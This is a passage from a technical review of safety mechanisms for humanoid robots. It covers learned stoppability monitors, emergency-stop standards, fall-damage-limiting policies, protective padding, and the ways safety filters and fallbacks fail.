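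The table compares simulation results for PRISM and for sampling at regular intervals throughout. The last two columns show how many states of each kind the monitor classified correctly.

| Method | Runs | Simulated stops | Stoppable | Unstoppable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, first round | 3 | 715 | 93.8% | 70.0% |
| PRISM, last round | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Regular sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
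| Regular sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |

PRISM performed almost as well as the best monitor while using 42% fewer simulated stops. Its advantage over regular sampling of 30 runs is harder to interpret, because PRISM used 24 more runs. After 30 runs, PRISM had used only 4,332 simulated stops and recognised 73.5% of unstoppable states, a smaller share than regular sampling recognised. A fairer test would sample all 54 runs at regular intervals, spaced widely enough to use the same number of simulated stops as PRISM.

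Sun and colleagues describe failed stops as rare, but 28.7% of the regularly sampled states from the 54 runs were unstoppable. The danger is highest while the robot picks up or puts down the object. Its feet are usually still then, and its upper body hits something as its arms return to their resting position.

If the monitor triggered the fallback before every such state, the robot might never pick anything up. The same problem arose in the corridor simulation, where a filter turned the robot back because its fallback had only one refuge. Here the remedy would be a fallback that first moves the hand clear of the conveyor. Sun and colleagues propose adding recovery policies that return the robot to a stoppable state before the stop begins, and using the monitor's results to improve the fallback.

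### The cost of each kind of error

If the monitor wrongly classifies a state as unstoppable, the robot stops or alerts its operator unnecessarily. If it wrongly classifies a state as stoppable, the robot continues into a situation where it may be unable to stop safely. Pressing the stop button could then cause the fall or collision it is meant to prevent.

Sun and colleagues measured how the threshold affects both errors. The table applies their error rates to 1,000 states, of which 300 are unstoppable, about the same share as in the task. Lowering the threshold makes the controller more cautious in these results, whereas lowering α in the formula makes it less cautious, so the threshold apparently applies to a danger score.

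| Threshold | Needless alarms | Unstoppable states missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 266 | 2 |
| 0.49 | 150 | 5 |
| 0.51 | 82 | 11 |
| 0.53 | 45 | 18 |
| 0.55 | 22 | 33 |
| 0.57 | 8 | 55 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.57 to 0.55 is an easy decision, since it adds 14 needless alarms and prevents 23 misses. Lowering it from 0.49 to 0.47 adds about 41 needless alarms for each miss prevented. That is still worthwhile if the robot might fall on a worker, but probably not if it works in an empty cell and a fall would only scratch its casing.

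These error rates apply to one task in one place. Sun and colleagues restrict the monitor to a known task and environment, so engineers who move the conveyor would need new simulated stops. When the simulated floor had more grip than in training, the monitor recognised only 74.7% of unstoppable states, down from 88.8%. Sun and colleagues explain that the robot's feet normally slip a little as it brakes, which absorbs some of its momentum. With more grip, the robot is more likely to tip over the edges of its feet. A rubber mat laid to make the floor safer could therefore make the monitor less reliable. Changes in joint damping and motor strength had almost no effect.

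### Trials with the real G1

Sun and colleagues recorded 40 runs by a real G1. An augmented-reality headset showed a virtual version of the workspace around the robot, so the robot could collide with the virtual conveyor without damaging anything. They then tested the monitors on five runs not used in training.

| Method | Runs | Simulated stops | Stoppable | Unstoppable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
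| Regular sampling | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Regular sampling | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

PRISM missed the fewest unstoppable states but raised a needless alarm on 30% of stoppable ones. Sun and colleagues regard this caution as an advantage, but moving the threshold would make any monitor more cautious. PRISM's two scores average about 82%, compared with 85% for each of the other two monitors. The trial therefore does not show that PRISM's sampling works better on real data.

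The starting states came from the real robot, but the labels came from simulated stops, so the 94.1% measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the robot will keep its balance, a monitor that makes the same mistake is counted as correct.

PRISM does not yet stop the robot by itself. It alerts a human operator, and Sun and colleagues leave automatic switching to future work.

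### Safe-Stop: standing still or going down

A warning is little help if the robot is already in an unstoppable state when someone presses the button. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (September 2026) adds a fallback for this case. Its method, Safe-Stop, uses a learned policy to try to bring the robot to a safe stop. If a safe stop looks infeasible, the robot switches to damping, in which the motors resist joint movement so that the robot goes down more slowly than it would without power.

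Two estimators make the choice. One learns from the results of actual attempts by the stop policy, much as PRISM's network does. The other learns a *Hamilton–Jacobi value*, which measures how close the robot will come to failure. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, give the basic rule for a fixed controller:

V(x) = the larger of ℓ(x) and V(next state).

The function ℓ is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, and V is the highest value ℓ reaches from now on. Suppose the robot may lean by at most 30 degrees, and it leans by 10, 28 and then 5 degrees as it stops. If ℓ is the lean minus the limit, its values are −20, −2 and −25, so V in the first state is −2. This shows that the robot stopped safely with only 2 degrees to spare, whereas a success label would be the same for a stop with a larger margin. Safe-Stop uses a version of V that also accounts for whether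 the robot reaches a safe resting state.

This rule passes information back only one step at a time during training, so errors in one state's value can spread to others. Chen and colleagues instead look ahead by a random number of steps and report more accurate predictions of falls and collisions in simulation and on a real humanoid.

Safe-Stop attempts to stop upright only if both estimators predict that it is feasible. Suppose each wrongly classifies as feasible 10% of the stops that would fail. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of those stops, but if their errors always coincide, the figure stays at 10%. Requiring agreement also makes the robot abandon more feasible stops. If each estimator wrongly rejects 5% of feasible stops, the robot will abandon between 5% and 10% of them.

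Those rejections are worse than PRISM's false alarms, which lead to a needless warning or a needless stop on two feet. A wrong rejection in Safe-Stop makes a robot go down when it could have stayed upright, so a designer can't keep making the estimators more cautious in the way that PRISM's threshold allows.

The stop policy and the estimators do not depend on what the robot was doing beforehand, and the paper reports that they work across diverse tasks without retraining. This is a clear advantage over PRISM, though it may not extend to collisions with furniture, which depend on the robot's position as well as its motion. The paper describes the combined decisions as "robust without sacrificing reactivity", which is too general to compare with PRISM's error rates.

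### What safety standards require

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest and then cuts it. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has come to rest. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, they supplement other protection, such as fences and light curtains, and the machine may not restart until a person resets it.

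A humanoid that keeps balancing under power fits category 2 best. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's stop to category 1, but note that the classification depends on whether and when the power goes off. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, Agility gave an earlier version of Digit a category 1 stop, which removes power after the robot has slowed down. This is safe only if the robot finishes in a posture it can hold without power, or if something else supports it.

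The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The current edition of its first part, ISO's *Robotics. Safety requirements*, came out in February 2025. It covers emergency, protective and normal stops (iTeh, *Robotics — Safety requirements*). A normal stop should not make the robot drop its load, and IBF Solutions explains that it is partly meant to discourage workers from using the emergency button for routine pauses.

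The standard also sets a minimum level of reliability. The previous edition required a redundant design and performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The new edition no longer requires redundancy if the failure rate is low enough, according to an interview in KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*.

ISO 25785-1 is a planned standard for robots that can fall over, which existing standards do not address. The proposal for it, which BSI published, points out that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around and that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed the new standard as a committee draft under review in June 2026. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* says that work began in July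 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around mid-2028.

ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. Robots in homes and shops come under ISO 13482, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed a revision of that standard as a final draft, also in June 2026. Six Chinese national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, as 北京日报 (*Beijing Daily*) reported in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At that speed, a robot that takes 1.3 seconds to respond and stop travels at most 65 centimetres.

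### Whether a learned monitor could qualify

Sun and colleagues' results do not support their claim that PRISM can already meet the requirements of SIL 2, a reliability grade for safety functions. They base the claim on PRISM's most cautious setting, which recognised over 99% of unstoppable states in simulation. A 99% success rate corresponds to SIL 2 only for functions that a machine needs about once a year or less. For functions in regular use, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, or 114 years. In simulation, the monitor missed 0.62% of unstoppable states at its most cautious setting, so if a robot needed it once a day, it would fail about every 161 days. On the recordings from the real robot it missed 5.9%, which would mean a failure every 17 days.

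Three of the Siemens engineers who worked on PRISM also wrote the later, more cautious study by Ding and colleagues. It concludes that a learned monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide the failure rate that certification needs. Engineers can estimate that rate for a power switch from data on how many cycles such switches last. No comparable data exists for a neural network, and demonstrating fewer than one failure per million hours by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure.

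Even with a perfect monitor, the robot would still depend on an uncertified balance controller to carry out the stop. On the G1, that controller runs on an ordinary computer with no safety rating. Ding and colleagues could assess the light curtain, emergency button and external controller with established methods, but not what happened after the stop command reached the robot.

For now, a learned monitor can serve as an extra layer of protection that the safety case does not rely on. Ding and colleagues treat their robot's own laser-based obstacle detection this way. The worst mistake such a layer can make on a robot arm is usually a needless stop, which does little harm. But each needless stop could make a humanoid fall, so engineers would have to show that the monitor prevents more falls than it causes.

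## Limiting damage when a fall cannot be avoided

Once a humanoid is certain to fall, every action takes it out of the safe set. Limiting the probability of failure no longer helps, so the designer has to limit the harm, which depends heavily on how the robot lands. Suppose a 40-kilogram robot hits the floor at 3 metres per second. The floor has to remove 120 newton-seconds of momentum however the robot lands. If that takes 0.02 seconds, the average force is 6,000 newtons on top of the robot's weight. If the robot folds its legs and rolls, so that landing takes 0.1 seconds, the average drops to 1,200 newtons.

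Most research on falling measures damage to the robot, because broken parts are expensive and easy to count, and experiments do not let robots fall on people. A landing that limits damage to the robot may still injure someone standing nearby.

The least damaging fall for a robot may also look unlike a human fall. An early learned policy, described in *Learning a Unified Control Policy for Safe Falling* (2017), fell much as people do. It reduced the largest impulse by catching the robot on its knees and hands, or directly on its hands if it was already leaning forward. But metal does not absorb impact as flesh does or heal afterwards, as *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and the hands of a full-size humanoid are among its most delicate parts.

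### SafeFall

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds two networks to a robot's existing walking controller. A fall predictor runs all the time, and a protective policy takes over only when the predictor classifies a fall as unavoidable.

The predictor receives the robot's tilt, rotation and joint motion 50 times a second. To train it, Meng and colleagues simulated 81,920 runs of a Unitree G1 and disrupted them with pushes, slips, trips, delays and other faults. Nobody can say exactly when a stumble becomes an unavoidable fall, so they left the doubtful period out of the training. In one version, they labeled the first two-thirds of a run that ended in a fall as safe and the last 0.2 seconds as falling. If the robot hit the ground after 3 seconds, the 0.8 seconds in between had no label.

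This version gave 0.41 seconds of warning and misclassified 0.06% of stable states. Lengthening the falling period to 0.4 seconds increased the warning to 0.70 seconds and the error rate to 0.16%.

Even an error rate of 0.06% may be too high, because at 50 predictions a second it amounts to 108 errors an hour, and a single one could trigger the protective policy and make a stable robot fall. The number should be much lower in ordinary walking, because errors tend to cluster and the simulated runs included deliberate disturbances. Gentle pushes never triggered the policy on the real robot, but Meng and colleagues do not say how many they tried.

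The protective policy is trained by reinforcement learning, using a model of what damages the robot. Force on the head or hands has a weight of 1,000, force on the shoulders or shins a weight of 1, and force on the torso, thighs or elbows a weight of 0.5. Ten newtons on a hand are therefore penalized as heavily as 10,000 on a shoulder. The weights reflect what each part costs to replace and how much the robot needs it. The policy is also penalized for overloading joints and motors, but the model does not represent people the robot might fall on.

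Meng and colleagues compared four responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls, at speeds of up to 4 metres per second.

| Response | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

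SafeFall's headline results are reductions of 68.3% in contact force and 78.4% in joint torque, compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. Damping, the last resort in Safe-Stop, is a fairer comparison. SafeFall cut contact force by 59% and joint torque by 57% compared with damping, which is still a large gain.

Much of that gain came from practising realistic falls. After a first stage of training from random poses, the robot still hit its head or hands in 43% of falls. A second stage, which started from failures of the walking controller and used a more detailed collision model, reduced this to 0.7%. The finished policy often folds the legs so that the lower body lands first. It also turns the waist by 180 degrees, which is farther than a human can.

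Meng and colleagues tested their method on a real G1 with pushes, a misstep off a 30-centimetre platform and a trip while running at 3 metres per second. Their method's peak impulse over a tenth of a second was 286 newton-seconds, 22% lower than the 367 for damping. They say this matches their simulations, where the closest measure fell by 18%. But impulse is the quantity a good landing changes least, because the floor must remove the robot's momentum however the robot lands. The hardware test therefore supports the method but does not confirm the much larger cut in force.

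The protective policy also worked with a different walking controller in simulation, with only the predictor retrained, and halved the peak contact force relative to damping. The policy cannot handle stairs or ledges because it has no information about the ground. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) addresses this with a policy that uses vision to soften falls and stand up again on varied terrain.

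### VAPS: continue, abort or fall

SafeFall has two options, to continue or to fall. A robot that makes an error during a somersault may have a third, which is to abandon the somersault and still land on its feet. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents VAPS, a system built around this option.

In one study, the task policy imitates a recorded human flip. Each training episode ended as soon as the robot strayed from the recording, so the policy never practised recovering. Two fallback policies handle these deviations. The abort policy is rewarded for staying upright with both feet on the ground, and the protective-fall policy is penalised for force on the head and hands and for overloaded joints. Training for both started from moments when disturbances had interrupted the task policy's flips.

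For the task policy and the abort policy, a network estimates

V_i(x) is the probability that only the feet touch the ground during the next H steps if policy i controls the robot from state x.

At 50 steps a second, an H of 50 covers one second. Ju and colleagues trained the estimators on simulated runs of each policy. At each step, the robot continues the flip if V_task is above 0.2. If not, it aborts when V_abort is above 0.87 and otherwise falls protectively.

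Suppose a disturbance halfway through a flip lowers V_task from 0.9 to 0.15, while V_abort is 0.92. The robot abandons the flip and tries to land on its feet. A tenth of a second later, V_abort drops to 0.6, so the robot stops trying to land upright and protects its head and hands. It never switches back to an earlier policy in this sequence during the same flip, which prevents chattering (rapid switching between policies).

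The first threshold is low because Ju and colleagues wanted to interrupt at most 1% of flips that were going well. A high second threshold makes the robot abort only when a landing looks very likely, because a failed abort can end in any position, including head first.

The system was tested on a simulated G1 doing front flips under strong random disturbances. The last column covers only the attempts that ended in a fall.

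| Controller | Flip completed | Falls | Head contact | Mean peak head force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% | 955 N |
| With abort only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 1,076 N |
| With protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% | 22 N |
| VAPS, with both | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 29 N |

VAPS nearly eliminated head contact but lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, which means it interrupted about one in 25 of the flips that the task policy would have completed. This is above the 1% target, although that target applied to a separate set of stable runs. Results were similar for side flips by a second simulated humanoid, the LimX Oli. Success dropped from 80.7% to 79.2%, falls from 19.3% to 9.1%, and head contact from 15.5% to 1.1%.

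In the abort-only row, where the abort policy was the only fallback, the robot fell in 7.4% of attempts. Adding the protective fall, as VAPS does, caused 18.7 more falls per 100 attempts and prevented 3.4 head contacts, or between five and six extra falls for each head contact avoided. That trade-off is worthwhile in an empty laboratory if the head contains many cameras. With people within reach, an engineer might prefer the abort-only system because it falls less often, or at least a lower threshold for attempting the abort.

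### Why a single network did worse

VAPS needs three policies, two estimators and a switching rule, so Ju and colleagues tested whether one network could replace them all. They added the protective policy's penalties to the task policy's reward. With the best version, the robot completed 61.9% of flips but still fell in 37.9% of attempts and hit its head in 24.0%. Higher penalties disrupted training. A network trained from scratch cut the flip short or did not attempt it. A single reward also could not accommodate both fallbacks, because landing upright and falling safely require opposite movements.

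Ju and colleagues then trained a network to imitate an ideal version of VAPS, which ran each policy from the same state in simulation and selected one that succeeded. With this network, the robot hit its head in 23.1% of attempts. Protective falls made up only 12.7% of the training examples after a switch, so they added more, along with states that the network had reached by itself. Head contact dropped to 10.1%, but the robot completed only 56.3% of flips and fell in 42.3% of attempts. Giving the network a memory of earlier observations brought little improvement.

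Ju and colleagues conclude that the single networks learned how to fall but not when to give up the flip. VAPS makes that decision using a number an engineer can inspect and change. The result may not extend to slower movements, where the aims conflict less. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes a single policy that prevents falls, softens impacts and gets the robot up again, but Ju and colleagues did not test it on their flips.

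### What eighteen real trials establish

Ju and colleagues also ran side flips on a real LimX Oli. When they triggered the abort policy by hand mid-flip, the robot landed on its feet in 17 of 19 trials. The protective fall kept the head and hands safe in 12 of 16 trials. They then tested the whole system, raising the first threshold to 0.3 so that the system would intervene more often. In 15 of 18 trials, the policy in control at the end achieved its aim.

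| Policies used | Trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy only | 2 | 2 |
| Task policy, then abort | 10 | 9 |
| Task policy, abort, then protective fall | 4 | 3 |
| Task policy, then protective fall | 2 | 1 |

These trials are impressive for a machine in mid-air and show that the switching works outside the simulator, but they are too few to establish how reliable it is. The 95% upper bounds on the failure rates are 30% for the abort, 48% for the protective fall and 38% for the full system. Even 18 successes in 18 trials would have left a bound of 15%, so trials on this scale cannot rule out fairly common failures.

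In a separate test, the estimator for the task policy correctly classified all 13 flips, eight successful and five failed, with an average warning of 0.54 seconds. Because the test included only five failures, the estimator's true miss rate for failures could still be as high as 45%.

An engineer can calculate the stopping distance of a braking rule, but no comparable calculation exists for these fallbacks. SafeFall and VAPS both rely on learned policies and predictors, with no proof that these will work. The predictor and the fallback could fail together in a state unlike those in the simulated failures.

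VAPS may be most useful while a robot is still learning. Ju and colleagues used it to supervise 16 versions of a task policy, saved at different stages of training. Each version needed a new estimator for the task policy, but the fallbacks stayed the same. In simulation, VAPS protected the robot's head with all 16 versions.

### FAITH: the least harmful action

A filter that makes the smallest permitted correction cannot choose an action when none is permitted. Suppose a cart must stay within 1 metre of a central point and can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. If it is 0.8 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 1 metre per second, it needs 0.5 metres to stop. It will overshoot the limit by at least 0.3 metres, and any action other than full braking will increase the overshoot.

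Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a filter that covers both situations. It learns to choose the command u that minimises

‖u − u_task‖² + λ × max(0, Q(x, u) + δ).

Q(x, u) is the peak harm the robot will reach if it takes action u in state x and then behaves as safely as possible. Q is zero or less if the robot can stay safe, and δ is a margin. If some action makes Q + δ zero or less, the second term can be zero, and the filter makes the smallest correction that achieves this. If no action does, a large λ makes the second term dominate, so the filter moves towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm.

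Zhang and colleagues prove that the action chosen by an ideal filter of this kind has a predicted harm at most D²/λ above the lowest possible, where D is the greatest distance between two possible actions. For commands between −1 and 1, D is 2, so a λ of 400 limits the excess to 0.01. The bound applies to predicted harm, and the network that predicts it may be wrong. In a simulation of the cart, the average peak overshoot from starting states where failure was unavoidable was 0.1499, the same as for the exact optimal controller.

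In the more ambitious test, a simulated G1 was pushed while next to a region representing a person. Harm was measured by how deeply any part of the robot entered the region, and a fall outside it counted as safe. Over 4,096 trials, the robot stayed out of the region 85.5% of the time with FAITH and 21.5% without a filter. It learned to give up its balance and fall away from the region when the push was too hard.

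A much simpler barrier function, which only adjusted the walking command, kept the robot out of the region in 84.5% of trials. The difference from FAITH could be due to chance. FAITH also earned less task reward, 80.0 compared with 115.5, because it sacrificed balance. In the trials where every method failed, the average peak intrusion was 0.153 with FAITH, 0.165 with the best barrier setting and 0.253 without a filter. Making a robot fall away from people is a sensible aim, but in these results FAITH did so only slightly better than the barrier function.

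In tests with boxes in place of the person, a real G1 robot regained its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. Zhang and colleagues describe these tests as qualitative and report no success rate. They did not measure how sensor noise or delays affect the robot's choice.

### Soft materials

Padding works without the sensors, running computer and powered motors that all three systems need as the robot goes down. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered a 42-kilogram humanoid with a material that is flexible in normal use and stiffens within a millisecond of an impact. When they dropped a 5-kilogram weight from 1 metre, a 6-millimetre layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 25.8 kilonewtons, and a 12-millimetre layer cut it to 11.2.

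Simulations of 1,300 falls were used to find out where to put the padding. Most damage occurred on the sides of the body and around protruding joints, which matched the damage on scrapped robots. Without padding, the real robot suffered severe failures after one or two dynamic falls. With padding, it completed more than 30 falls and recoveries without visible damage, including falls caused by cutting the power. It also survived a fall down a long staircase and a drop from a second-storey platform.

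The padding did not restrict the joints or noticeably heat the motors during ten minutes of walking. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested how the material ages, and its performance may change with temperature, humidity and repeated impacts. The cameras and laser scanners remain exposed, but a learned falling policy can help protect them by turning padded areas towards the ground. Wang and colleagues trained one that lands the robot on its thickly padded knees, and the padding still works if the policy fails.

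### Harm to people nearby

Padding also softens the blow to whatever the robot hits. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it reduced the maximum pressure on the floor by 42%, and on a punching bag struck by the robot's arm by 59%. This is more direct evidence about bystanders than SafeFall or VAPS provides, but a test on a punching bag cannot establish whether the blow would break a person's ribs. Padding also does not make the robot lighter, so the robot could still pin a child to the floor.

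Engineers can measure injury risk more directly, as Paez-Granados and Billard did with crash-test dummies and a wheeled robot. Earlier crash tests by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues suggested that a robot of any weight is unlikely to cause a dangerous head injury at speeds up to about 2 metres per second. That result applies only if the head is free to move, but a falling humanoid can trap someone's head against the floor.

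A falling humanoid can also exceed that speed. If a robot of height L topples like a stiff pole, its top hits the floor at a speed of √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives an average humanoid height of 1.63 metres. The head of a robot that tall would hit the floor at about 6.9 metres per second. Bending the legs would reduce this speed, and the robot would hit a standing person earlier in its fall, when it is moving more slowly.

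*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids and people. Falls onto a person were the largest group, with 18 events (14%). The events came from research papers, company reports and online videos, so this share depends on what people publish and film and is not an injury rate.

A policy that protects the robot can increase the danger to people. SafeFall's damage model favours landing on the torso, a heavy part of the robot, and the robot sometimes throws out an arm to brace itself. FAITH accounts for where people are, but it measures only how far the robot intrudes into their space. By that measure, a hand that reaches 20 centimetres into that space counts as worse than a torso that drops 10 centimetres into it, even though the torso is heavier.

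A robot can also hurt someone without falling, and a fall predictor does not protect against that. In June 2026, a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration, and engineers said it was functioning "as intended" (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*).

Prather and Keller say that safe contact limits for humanoids are still completely unknown, because the existing limits were developed for single robot arms. They suggest soft contact points, airbags, overhead supports and tests of whether a robot can fall in a chosen direction. As an example, not a proposed rule, they describe a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its direction and speed. When someone enters the zone, the robot would stand nearly still on both feet, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it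 lost power. For a robot of average height, the zone would cover about 8.3 square metres, almost twice the floor area of the cell in which Ding and colleagues tested their G1.

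## How fallbacks themselves fail

A fallback controller can fail in four ways. The prediction used to decide when to activate it can be wrong. It can take over when nothing is wrong. A fault in the task policy's sensors or computer can also disable the fallback. The fallback can also work as designed but still fail in a situation its designers did not foresee.

### Predicting the wrong outcome

A monitor that simulates the robot's next move is only as reliable as its simulation. In the braking example, a dusty floor turned a safe stop into a collision. Simulations of robot arms that handle objects must be even more accurate, because an error of a few millimetres can make the hand knock over a glass.

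*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured how accurate a filter needs to be, using three vision-language-action models in simulation. These models are partly random, so each can generate 16 different half-second motions in the same situation. The filter tries the first motion in an exact copy of the simulated world. If that motion breaks a safety rule, the filter tries the other 15 and chooses the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two fallbacks that lift the hand about 2 centimetres, either straight up or slightly away from the nearest object that the robot should leave alone. A motion is unsafe if, for example, the robot pushes such an object more than 5 millimetres or a contact force exceeds 200 newtons.

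With this perfect prediction, the share of safe attempts rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain came mostly from one task with a coffee mug. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten tasks, the model π0.5's share of safe attempts rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. Its task completion rate fell from 88.0% to 83.0%, but the share of attempts that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

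Bolla then gave the filter slightly wrong object positions. A median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of the loss came from the 5-millimetre rule. With errors of this size, a stationary object appears to have moved more than 5 millimetres about 18% of the time. The filter then treats the rule as already broken and ignores further pushes. When Bolla removed this effect, the losses fell to 39% and 21%.

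A low median error can also hide large errors. One network located the objects to be avoided with a median error of 0.56 millimetres, but a tenth of its errors exceeded 3.4 millimetres. For random errors with nearly the same median, a tenth exceed about 1 millimetre. The filter's safety gain was 6.5 points smaller with the network than with those random errors. Errors in physical properties also matter. On LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction harmed the filter's choices more than a position error of 9.4 millimetres did.

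### Why recognising danger is easier than choosing a safe action

Learned models did far worse than the exact simulator. Bolla trained six networks to predict whether a motion would break a safety rule. Across all situations, the best network separated dangerous cases from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.864, but one that received no information about the proposed motion did as well as any of the others. When the other five ranked the 16 motions available in a single situation, they scored between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing.

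A network can score well at recognising unsafe motions by noticing that the hand is close to a glass, whatever the hand does next. Choosing a motion means comparing 16 similar ones, some of which might clear the glass by a millimetre while others touch it. A 3-millimetre position error hardly affects whether the glass looks close, but it can reverse the ranking of the motions. In a small set of decisions with a median position error of 2.35 millimetres, the simulator still recognised unsafe motions with an AUROC of 0.95, but its success at picking a safe one fell from 100% to 61%. A random choice would succeed 28% of the time.

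The networks also had few chances to learn to tell safe motions from unsafe ones, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 training situations (3.6%) offered both. More such situations might improve the rankings, so the experiment does not rule out learned models.

The best remedy in these tests was a fallback that differed clearly from the policy's own plans. On one set of tasks, when π0.5's first motion was unsafe, none of 64 proposed motions was safe in 43% of situations. Bolla also tried the two lifting motions without ranking the policy's alternatives, and came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety on one set of tasks and 3.5 points on the other. The filter still needed the exact simulator to decide when to lift. It also took 5 to 8 seconds to deal with an unsafe motion, while the robot needs a decision every quarter of a second.

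Positions are uncertain on a real robot, so a filter can require an action to be safe for every position an object might have. If a glass may be up to 3 millimetres from its measured position, the filter treats it as 3 millimetres wider on every side. This protects the glass, but on a crowded table the hand may have no permitted path. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes work on this approach and on a probabilistic version, in which better estimates allow a less cautious filter.

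### Intervening when nothing is wrong

Filters sometimes intervene needlessly because they evaluate actions by the fallback's path, as in the corridor simulation. In other cases, they lack the information to tell a safe situation from a dangerous one, so they block the action in both.

To count needless interventions, researchers have to know which actions were safe. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian determined this by simulation in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze where a block appears in a random place, and the fallback controller brakes the ball. For each recorded action, they simulated the action followed by braking and labelled it safe only if the ball touched nothing. Actions labelled safe therefore keep the ball in the recoverable set, and a filter that refuses one has intervened needlessly.

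The filters work from a compressed version of the camera images and the ball's position and speed. In the first of three designs, an ordinary world model produces this compressed version. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate network on the labels.

Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter on dangerous actions so that it would accept about 2% of them. Calibrating on successful runs limits false alarms instead. The table also includes a filter that uses the true positions of the ball and block.

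| Source of the filter's information | Safe actions refused | Block dangers accepted | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |
| True positions | 26% | not reported | 74% | 3% |
| No filter | none | all | 72% | 48% |

With the separate network, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter and had far fewer contacts. Even the filter given true positions rejected 26% of safe actions, so needless rejections came both from missing information and from mistakes by the small network that turned the information into a decision.

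To measure the effect of the information itself, Mootz and colleagues sorted similar situations and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to avoid the dangerous one. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that lie in such mixed cells. Mootz and colleagues prove that such a filter must refuse at least that share of safe actions to accept none of the dangerous actions in the data.

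The overlap was 96–97% for the ordinary world model, 94–96% for the one trained with labels and 44–46% for the separate network. The actual filters blocked fewer safe actions than these figures suggest, because they could make different decisions within a cell and were allowed to miss 2% of dangers. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells, and the separate network's fell to 37% with twice as many groups of situations. The measure is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a robot will stop.

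The ordinary world model had discarded information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with an action that was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter that used this model rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so the missing information caused both needless stops and missed dangers. The filter still met its overall 2% limit because that limit also covered collisions with walls. The separate network's filter made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

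A separate safety network is the best remedy here, though the evidence comes from one simulated maze. Its filter also let the ball touch a wall in 6% of runs, more than either of the other two designs. The 2% limit applied to random actions like those in the calibration data, but a planner's actions may differ.

Engineers can also reduce needless interventions by relaxing the limit on missed dangers. If the filter on the ordinary world model were allowed to miss 10% of dangers instead of 2%, it would refuse about 11% of safe actions instead of 30%. But *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising an alarm threshold merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. It also recommends recording which actions the policy proposed and which the robot carried out, because frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy.

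### One fault that disables both controllers

Suppose a task policy overlooks one obstacle in 1,000 and a separate monitor also overlooks one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both overlook the same obstacle one time in a million. But if 5% of each system's errors come from a shared cause, such as dirt on a laser they both use, this happens about one time in 20,000, or roughly 50 times as often.

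The office robot is an extreme case because its policy and its hand-designed controller use the same laser. Neither can detect a glass door, nor can any monitor that calculates stopping distance from the same scan. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a shared map or world model can cause the same kind of failure, and calls on developers to report which sensors a safeguard depends on.

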